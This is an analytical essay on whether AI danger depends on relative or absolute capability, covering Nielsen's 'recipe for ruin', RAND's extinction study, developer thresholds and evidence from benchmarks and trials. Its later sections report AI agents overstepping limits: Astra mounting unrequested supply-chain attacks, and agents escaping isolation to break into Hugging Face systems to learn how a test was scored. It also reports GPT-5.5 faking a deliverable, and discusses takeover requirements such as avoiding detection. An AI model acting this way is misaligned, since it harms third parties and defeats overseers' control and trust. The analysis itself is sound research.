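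A ratio would avoid this problem, because capability divided by control rises in both cases. But it would still need a meaningful zero for each index, and nobody knows what twice as much control would mean. The contest formulas have the same weakness, because they need the strengths of humans and AI to be measured on a common scale, which doesn't exist.

The direction of the gap doesn't show whether people are safe either. The gap can widen for years before it matters if safeguards start out far stronger than they need to be, and it can narrow while safeguards remain inadequate. An average can also hide a serious weakness. If a company monitors every bank transfer its AI makes but never checks what the AI orders from laboratories, better monitoring of transfers would raise the company's average control score without making the laboratory orders any safer.

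Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing each safeguard with the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Some of these comparisons need no common scale. If a developer makes important changes to a model every two months and takes three months to test it thoroughly, the model in use will always be newer than the one that passed the tests. The developer could close that gap by testing faster or by waiting for the results before each release. A person who approves an AI's decisions can control them only if they have enough information, enough time to consider it and the authority to refuse. Without measuring the AI's intelligence, an investigator can find out whether a reviewer who approves 500 decisions an hour has any of these.

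## Dangers that depend on an absolute level of ability

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, was always far weaker than the Japanese state. By the mid-1990s it had recruited more than 10,000 people, and its leaders had gone from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about. Their attacks with sarin gas and other weapons killed dozens of people and affected thousands. The state's greater strength allowed the police to arrest the cult's leaders, but it did not protect the people who had already been exposed to the gas.

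A group can do enormous damage with this kind of attack without defeating anybody, so the view that danger depends on relative capability fits it poorly, though that view does fit a struggle for control of the world. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) notes that people who want to end the world have mostly not been very competent, and worries that AI could supply the competence.

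### Power for whoever uses the machine

Nielsen, a physicist, thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, whether people use that power or the machine uses it for itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding the world deeply enough to do great good also makes it possible to do great harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons.
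2. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity.
3. Superintelligent machines would speed up discovery, so people would find any such recipe sooner and need less expertise to use it.
4. Safeguards on individual AI systems would not keep the knowledge from spreading.
5. Superintelligence would therefore be an existential risk even if no machine ever escaped human control.

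The second premise is close to what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. Nielsen expects people to find one eventually, but he admits that this is partly an intuition, which physicists and chemists seem to share more often than economists do. Evidence is hard to find, because any recipe that someone could already describe in detail would not need a superintelligence to discover it.

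Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had misjudged how one ingredient would behave. The example shows that outstanding scientists can overlook a deadly possibility, but it is weak evidence that a cheap recipe for catastrophe exists, since the bomb took the resources of a superpower.

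Nielsen supports the fourth premise with work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen adds that armed forces, companies and open-source groups would each have reasons to build versions with weaker safeguards. The experiment is good evidence about models that anyone can download, but weaker evidence about a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse to retrain it. A rival might later release an equivalent model, though.

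If Nielsen is right, much alignment work misses the main problem. It speeds up the development of AI systems by making them more useful to customers, and it leaves the world just as vulnerable to whatever they discover. One reader of a reprint of Nielsen's talk replied that people could align a superintelligence to avoid developing technologies that institutions can't cope with. Scientists have sometimes seen such dangers early. They conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and they have warned against making mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. One careful developer could reasonably hope to align its system this way, but this would protect the world only if every developer with a comparable system did the same.

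The same reader pointed out that a rogue AI might not need any special technology. If machines ran most of the infrastructure and a great many robots, they could stop providing what people need to live. Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of his argument, with the AI itself as the recipe for ruin. But a recipe for ruin is supposed to require few resources, and this kind of takeover would require an enormous population of robots. Its success would depend on how strong the machines were compared with the people opposing them.

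Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with a rogue AI, but they would also increase the number of people clever enough to find and use a recipe for ruin. In 2025 Nielsen thought such enhancement was likely to increase that danger, but by 2026 he was no longer sure whether it would make the underlying problem better or worse.

### When defence falls behind

Nielsen says the best sceptical response is that defence improves too. People can screen orders for genetic material, control laboratory equipment and use AI to look for attackers. They have usually dealt with the problems of new technologies as they arose. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years.

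In some fields the same tool helps both attackers and defenders. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking, and noted that such models can strengthen defences as well as speed up attacks. A software company can use a model to find a flaw before criminals do, fix it once and send the fix to millions of customers. The argument that defenders also benefit is strongest in cases like this, but a hospital whose old machines no longer receive updates would gain little.

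Defenders can still lose if they are too slow. Nielsen points out that people may discover threats as fast as technology advances, but often have to rely on slower institutions to respond. If people discover one serious new danger every ten years and take five years to defend against each, they will be exposed about half the time. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast and the response still takes five years, they will face an average of five undefended dangers at any moment. Institutions would also have to respond ten times as fast, in six months, to bring exposure back down to about half the time.

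Protection can also be too expensive. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, although a box of matches costs very little. Nielsen uses this comparison to argue that society makes fire manageable by protecting buildings, not by making matches safe. He credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-containment laboratory space costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property, with both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. At that price, a 1,000-square-foot home would cost about a million dollars. Rich societies might protect many buildings this way after a terrible pandemic, but they probably wouldn't do it before one, and poor societies couldn't afford to.

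The third difficulty is that one success may be enough. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

$$\lambda = n\,a\,q$$

where

- $n$ is the number of people able to make the weapon;
- $a$ is the share of them who try in a given year;
- $q$ is the share of attempts that get past every defence.

Suppose that 1,000 people can make a weapon that could kill a tenth of humanity. If one in 1,000 of them attempts an attack each year and a tenth of the attempts succeed, there will be one successful attack every ten years. If AI raises the number of able people to 100,000 and nothing else changes, there will be ten a year. Defenders could return to one every ten years by reducing the share of attempts that succeed from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Stopping 99.9 per cent of burglaries would be an excellent result for a police force, but one successful attack of this kind every ten years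 would still be intolerable.

Aviation avoids all three difficulties. A crash is visible at once, it costs the airline and the manufacturer a great deal, and it leaves the rest of the industry intact to learn from it. Nielsen expects many harms from superintelligence to resemble pollution more than crashes, since they would stay hidden for a long time and fall on people outside the company that caused them.

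Defences also affect how much ability counts as dangerous. Nielsen pointed out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a pathogen might devastate one population and do nothing to another that is already immune. The order of invention matters too, since a missile shield is worth more if it comes before the missiles. An absolute threshold is therefore fixed only for a given state of the world's defences. The exception would be a technology that no preparation could defend against, in which case the only protection would be not to develop it.

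Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause widespread destruction but not human extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten everyone, but doing so took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction for much less money.

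### Below human level

The level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous need not be high. A harmful task requires only certain skills, so an AI that has them can be dangerous even if it is weak at everything else. Serious danger can therefore begin before "human-level" AI, the point where people often place it.

An AI may not need every skill a human would use for the task. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably judged positions worse than their opponents but made up for it by examining far more moves. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs by exploiting a blind spot that a moderately good human player would not have had. Against someone who didn't know about the blind spot, the program was still superhuman. A list of things AI can't do is reassuring only if the harm requires at least one of them and nothing else can replace it.

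The person using the AI can also supply what it lacks. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no goals or understanding of politics, but its makers had chosen the target and planned the operation. Similarly, an AI that is very bad at long-term planning could be dangerous to the public if its user were good at planning.

Even modest help can matter a lot when a project has many steps. Suppose there are five, and a beginner has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent. If an AI that is worse than a human expert raises the chance at each step to 80 per cent, the beginner's overall chance rises to 33 per cent. But if the fifth step requires a material that the beginner has only a 2 per cent chance of getting, and the AI can't help with that, the overall chance stays below 1 per cent.

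Nuclear weapons seem to fit the second case. According to Nielsen, at least two people worked out plausible designs for home-made bombs in the 1970s. They had much of the necessary knowledge, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because the material is so hard to get.

One important dispute about biological weapons is whether making them requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. If it does, a model trained on text may give a beginner little help. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge the assumption that tacit knowledge is essential and warn that safety assessments based on it could create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case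 shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills, but chemistry differs from biology, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The demands are much greater if the harm is human extinction. In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause it. The team's leader, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

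The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

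They examined three scenarios. For nuclear war, they found no plausible route to extinction, since people are too numerous and too widely dispersed for the existing weapons to kill them all. They could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so an attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. In the third scenario, the team judged that deliberately heating the planet could make it uninhabitable, which might refute their hypothesis. But it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025).

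The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction and would fail without any one of them. They belong to different categories:

| What the AI would need | Category | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | A goal rather than an ability | How people build and instruct the AI |
| Control of key physical systems | Access, which it might gain by techne such as hacking | What owners permit and how well they protect the systems |
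| The ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection | Intelligence and techne | How alert and well equipped the people are |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | Techne | Whether machines can supply their own power and repairs |

Only the last is mainly an absolute level of ability. An AI that needs people to repair its power stations can't outlast them, however skilful or clumsy its enemies are. The second and third depend largely on the opposition, so they are closer to relative advantage.

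Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, but he stresses that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The study is therefore good evidence that causing extinction would be very hard while people are still resisting. It is less informative about an AI that has already taken control, which would no longer have to hide or hurry.

The study doesn't contradict Nielsen either. He counts a technology that kills more than 90 per cent of people as a recipe for ruin, but that disaster would fall far short of RAND's standard because some 800 million people would survive. A human group that used AI to cause it would also need the AI to do less, since the group would have its own objective and could act physically, and the AI would not have to keep running afterwards. Vermeer's recommendations include fewer nuclear weapons and better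 pandemic surveillance, which would reduce the danger from people as well as from machines.

### The thresholds that developers use

AI companies have had to decide in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI. Each area has two levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce what OpenAI calls "unprecedented new pathways". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

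The Decoder reports that OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale and cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.

Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower level covers significant help with known weapons for people with only basic technical training, and the higher level covers novel weapons. Anthropic's test for AI research is whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

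| Threshold | What a model must do, in brief | Kind of bar |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give beginners meaningful help to make known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Uplift |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without human help | Mostly fixed |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Partly uplift, partly dependent on defences |
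| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Break into many well-defended systems without human help | Dependent on defences |
| OpenAI, AI research, High | Help each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Uplift |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or cut the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 | Fixed or uplift |
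| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic training | Uplift |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Significantly help capable groups to go beyond known weapons | Uplift |
| Anthropic, AI research | Double the pace of progress | Uplift |

The uplift thresholds are relative to earlier tools rather than to an opponent. A model that gave every beginner in the world the same help would therefore still cross the threshold for biology. And because OpenAI compares the model with the tools of a particular year, the threshold stays fixed as technology advances.

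Developers who compare each new model with the tools available at the time could pass a dangerous level of ability without any single model setting off an alarm. Suppose that the threshold is a 50 per cent increase in a beginner's capability, and that each new model makes the beginner 20 per cent more capable than the last one did. No model reaches the threshold, but after five models the beginner is about two and a half times as capable as at the start.

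The cybersecurity thresholds move in another way, because what counts as "well-defended" changes over time. A model of the same ability could be Critical in one year and not in another, which is sensible if the defences really have improved. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September, it made Astra the first of its models to be placed at that level.

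A model can pass Anthropic's test for AI research while well below human level. If AI instantly did half of the researchers' work and could do none of the rest, the work would take half the time and the pace of progress would double. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would have to do nine-tenths of the work instantly. Experiments and computing power might limit the gain further, but a model can have a very large effect without matching a researcher at everything.

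These thresholds cover takeover less well. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests as areas for further research, and OpenAI was still developing evaluations for them. These three abilities resemble the ones on RAND's list that depend on how capable the overseers are, so a fixed score would be a poor measure of them.

Competition also affects what a company does when a model reaches a threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Where a danger depends on whether an ability is available at all, a second model adds little to what attackers can already do. But the first developer might withdraw its model or improve its safeguards, and attackers need only one system that fails to stop them. If five similar models each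 had an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious safeguard failure, the chance of at least one failing would be 41 per cent.

### Raising everyone's ability equally

One way to classify a danger is to ask whether it would stay the same if everyone's ability, including that of attackers, defenders and AI systems, were multiplied by the same factor. If it would, the danger depends on relative advantage, and if it would grow, it depends at least partly on an absolute level of ability. The test uses multiplication because adding the same amount to both sides can change the odds in the contest formulas.

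Takeover is mostly a relative danger. If an AI becomes ten times as good at hacking and the people guarding the computers become ten times as good at stopping it, its chance of taking over stays about the same. The exception is that the AI must be able to run without people, which requires a fixed level of ability. An AI that still needs human engineers might have good reason to leave them in charge of the power stations, and a general rise in ability could remove that reason.

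Engineered pandemics fail the test because the danger can grow even when everyone's ability rises equally. Suppose that everyone becomes twice as capable, and as a result 100 times as many people can make a dangerous pathogen. If attempts rise in proportion and better defences halve the share that succeed, the expected number of successful attacks rises fiftyfold. The danger might not grow if doubling the defenders' ability let them stop nearly every attempt, so the test can't replace evidence about offence and defence.

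Economic displacement depends mostly on relative ability. A translator who charges $20 a page might lose her customers to an AI that charges $2. If both become twice as productive and halve their prices, she charges $10 and the AI charges $1, and the customers still prefer the AI. But how badly she suffers depends partly on absolute productivity. If farmers and builders have also become twice as productive, food and housing should be cheaper, and any savings or public support she has will go further.

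## Test scores and practical results in current AI systems

Most of the evidence about AI systems comes from tests, but a client who replaces a translator with an AI system cares about the translations. If techne follows intelligence closely, high test scores are a good guide to what a system can do in the world. Otherwise, high scores may lead people to overestimate the risk from a system, and low scores may lead them to underestimate it.

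### Two measures of progress

Most tests are useful for only a few years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the best models tend to get close to full marks on a test within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining 41 tests into a single scale.

The method estimates the capability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. As Epoch AI explains, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult tests, and a test counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. A model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

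$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where

- $p$ is the expected score, from 0 to 1;
- $C$ is the model's capability, which is its value on the index;
- $D$ is the difficulty of the test;
- $a$ is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability.

The table applies the formula to two invented tests, with $a$ at 0.2 for both.

| Model's index | Easy test ($D$ = 130) | Hard test ($D$ = 155) |
|---|---|---|
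| 142 | 92% | 7% |
| 150 | 98% | 27% |
| 167 | 99.9% | 92% |

Raising the index from 142 to 150 hardly changes the score on the easy test but nearly quadruples it on the hard one. One real model, a version of GPT-5 mini, has an index of about 142. It scored 78 per cent on mock mathematics competition problems but only 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has an index of about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) has 167. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. It therefore makes no sense to call GPT-6 Astra 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

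The index measures something closer to intelligence than to techne, because it summarises how well models solve set problems. But it measures intelligence imperfectly, since a model's scores rise with knowledge from training and with practice on similar problems, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would exclude. A single number also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a measure closer to techne. It gives AI agents a computer and asks them to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of its researchers explains in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would take to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it should complete half the time. A curve of roughly this form shows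 how success falls as tasks get longer:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, and $k$ is how quickly success falls. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a $k$ of 1 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person two hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80 per cent horizon to decide how much work to hand over without review.

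Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) has since added more tasks, but it still has too few long ones to distinguish the best models. As of early October 2026, the page's last update was on 8 May, four months before GPT-6 Astra came out.

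A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person two days, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, which many jobs lack.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to complete five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a virus that does not cause disease.

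The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 could search the internet, but with every AI tool blocked. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using AI models, but received no training in laboratory technique or guidance on which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had access to AI.

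The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to estimate AI's effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

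Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

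In the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On one coding task, novices with AI scored 0.78 on average and those without it scored 0.17. Novices with AI often scored close to experts. AI made little difference only on a set of long written problems in virology.

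The two studies used different people and tasks, so the difference between their results does not measure how hard physical work is. But the laboratory trial suggests some reasons for the gap. AI models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice may miss errors that an expert might catch. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI became less convinced of its usefulness, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

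The trial also bears on the dispute about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a teacher, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it. That partly supports Brent and McKelvey, who doubt that tacit knowledge is such a barrier. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

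### More code but few extra releases

Software is less dependent on physical work, but here too a large gain at one stage can shrink by the last. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan summarised their study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

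If both figures applied to the same programmers, they would be producing 2.8 times as much code activity and 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much activity per release. Some of the extra activity may have gone into improving existing programs, and some may have produced code that still needed review or that nobody needed. The result fits the bottlenecks described earlier, since writing code faster doesn't by itself speed up testing or decisions about what to build.

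People have limited time and already use many programs, so a thousand excellent new ones would partly compete with one another for the same users. Flat download numbers suggest that AI hasn't yet helped programmers reach more people, but they are weak evidence about the quality of what programmers write.

### An AI agent's research papers

AI research is an especially important skill to test because machines that could do it might improve themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have this skill, using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had to investigate each question and write its own paper, which an author of the original then reviewed. Since the originals were not yet public,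 the agent could not have seen the answers.

One question was about the characters, or "personas", that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, additional computing power for experiments, and the open web. It could delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism.

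The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, but the only technical fault that needed a human was a bug in the software that ran the agent. The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

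The agent's main weakness was its research judgement. It started with sensible ideas, much like those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In both projects, it left more than half its model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious faults, including some that the human reviewers later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

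Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approaches to the questions. The study had no human-written comparison paper, so it can't show how harshly the same reviewers would have judged a person's work. The researchers included Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly, and the result fits their position. But the reviews were so severe that a modest bias would hardly have changed the verdict, and a further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar faults.

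Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have done much better on research tasks with a fixed score. For example, agents have beaten expert humans at speeding up the training of a small language model. Agents that excel at such tasks may still be poor at deciding which measure matters.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of practical work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, animation, data analysis and audio work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best AI agent could do only 2.5 per cent of the projects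 to a professional standard.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for three newer models. Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 per cent. The best result had risen about sixfold in less than eight months, though the best system still failed at about five out of six projects. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring, for instance, looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were not up to professional standards.

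Some of the rise came from changes to the test setup rather than better models. The amount each agent could spend on a project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The agents also had a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise their work. It is reasonable to include these resources because they are part of a system's techne, but the index can't show how much of the improvement came from the models alone.

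A success rate also doesn't show that a system is cheaper than a person. If Fable 5 always spent its full 150-dollar limit on every project, each acceptable project would cost about 950 dollars, compared with an average human price of about 630. The real cost was lower, because many projects didn't reach the limit. But a client would also have to find out which projects had succeeded. When the Center for AI Safety tried to automate that step, its AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of making it from the 3D model it was supposed to build, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model.

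Different measures of AI ability can be only loosely related. METR's time horizon rose from about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a figure that Anthropic cites in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share of freelance projects completed successfully rose only from 3.75 to 4.17 per cent, or from nine projects to ten. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the two models ran in different software. A more basic difference from METR's tests is that agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, so the usual way of calculating a time horizon doesn't work for these projects.

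Scores are higher on a more recent test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks with outcomes that can be checked. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score is 77.4 per cent, so it completes much of the work on many tasks that it fails. That average would be respectable in an examination, but a client may have no use for unfinished work, such as an incomplete tax return.

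Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't mean that AI could replace the people who do this work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve physical labour, talking to clients or results that take a long time to judge. Finding out what a client really wants may take up much of a professional's working week.

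### Persuading and hacking

AI has done much better in live conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Some experts could choose their topics, research them in advance, practise for hours and win a £1,000 bonus. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

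Experts then used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments, but they still lost to it. They matched it only when the researchers limited the AI to human reply speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly.

This is strong evidence against the view that trained humans are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about self-interest, because someone who gives money to a good cause may be glad they did. The AI also didn't have to earn anyone's trust over several years, as a politician or a chief executive must.

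The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. The attacks were simulated, so they are evidence of skill but not of how the model would fare against a particular company's defences.

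In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into real systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a brief independent investigation published the following month, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

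The incident shows that current agents can pool their work on a large scale and use it against a real organisation. It is less useful as a measure of their ability because there was no control group. Nobody knows how a team of human hackers would have done with the same starting access, or whether 70 agents could have done the same as 700. The attack also gained a foothold in only one company's systems, far short of the lasting control that a takeover would require.

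### Where the strong and weak results differ

The table lists four conditions that might explain why some practical results lag behind test scores. Its entries on feedback are rough descriptions of the work, not measurements.

| Case | Tools and access | Feedback | Copies | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in biology | Full laboratory for the novices, AI only as an adviser | Often takes days | A novice consulting one or more models | Essential |
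| Software releases | Ordinary programming tools | Fast for code, slow for users' reactions | Many people using AI separately | Very little |
| AI research | Computers, web access, AI reviewers | Fast for code, harder to use for ideas | One main agent with helpers | None |
| Freelance projects | Desktop with over 30 applications | Criticism from another agent, none from the client | A worker and a critic | None |
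| Persuasion | Text conversation | Arrives with each reply | One AI in a conversation | None |
| Simulated hacking | Simulated network | Usually fast | Repeated runs | None |
| Hugging Face | Real systems that OpenAI had not meant to open to the agents | Usually fast | About 1,200 | None |

The need for physical work explains part of the weak result in biology but none of the difficulty with research papers or freelance projects. Lack of tools doesn't explain those failures well either. The research agent had far more money and computing power than it used. Some freelance projects required professional software, which agents still operate poorly even when they have access to it.

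Feedback fits the pattern better. When a program fails to run, the computer reports an error, and an agent can change a line and try again within seconds. In conversation, each reply gives some sign of whether an argument has worked. A researcher, by contrast, may need weeks to discover that a question was badly chosen. However, the research agent received plenty of quick feedback from AI reviewers and didn't make good use of it. The reviewers identified the faults, but to correct them the agent would have had to think of a better study. Part of what it lacked was therefore intelligence, meaning good judgement about an unfamiliar problem, rather than equipment.

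The effect of running more copies is harder to assess, because only the Hugging Face case involved a large group of agents and nobody repeated it with a smaller one. More copies would probably help most with hacking, where many agents can search for weaknesses at once and all of them can use what one finds. It is less clear that 1,000 agents with poor research judgement would write a good paper. In persuasion, the AI's speed was enough to give it an advantage over one person at a time without extra copies.

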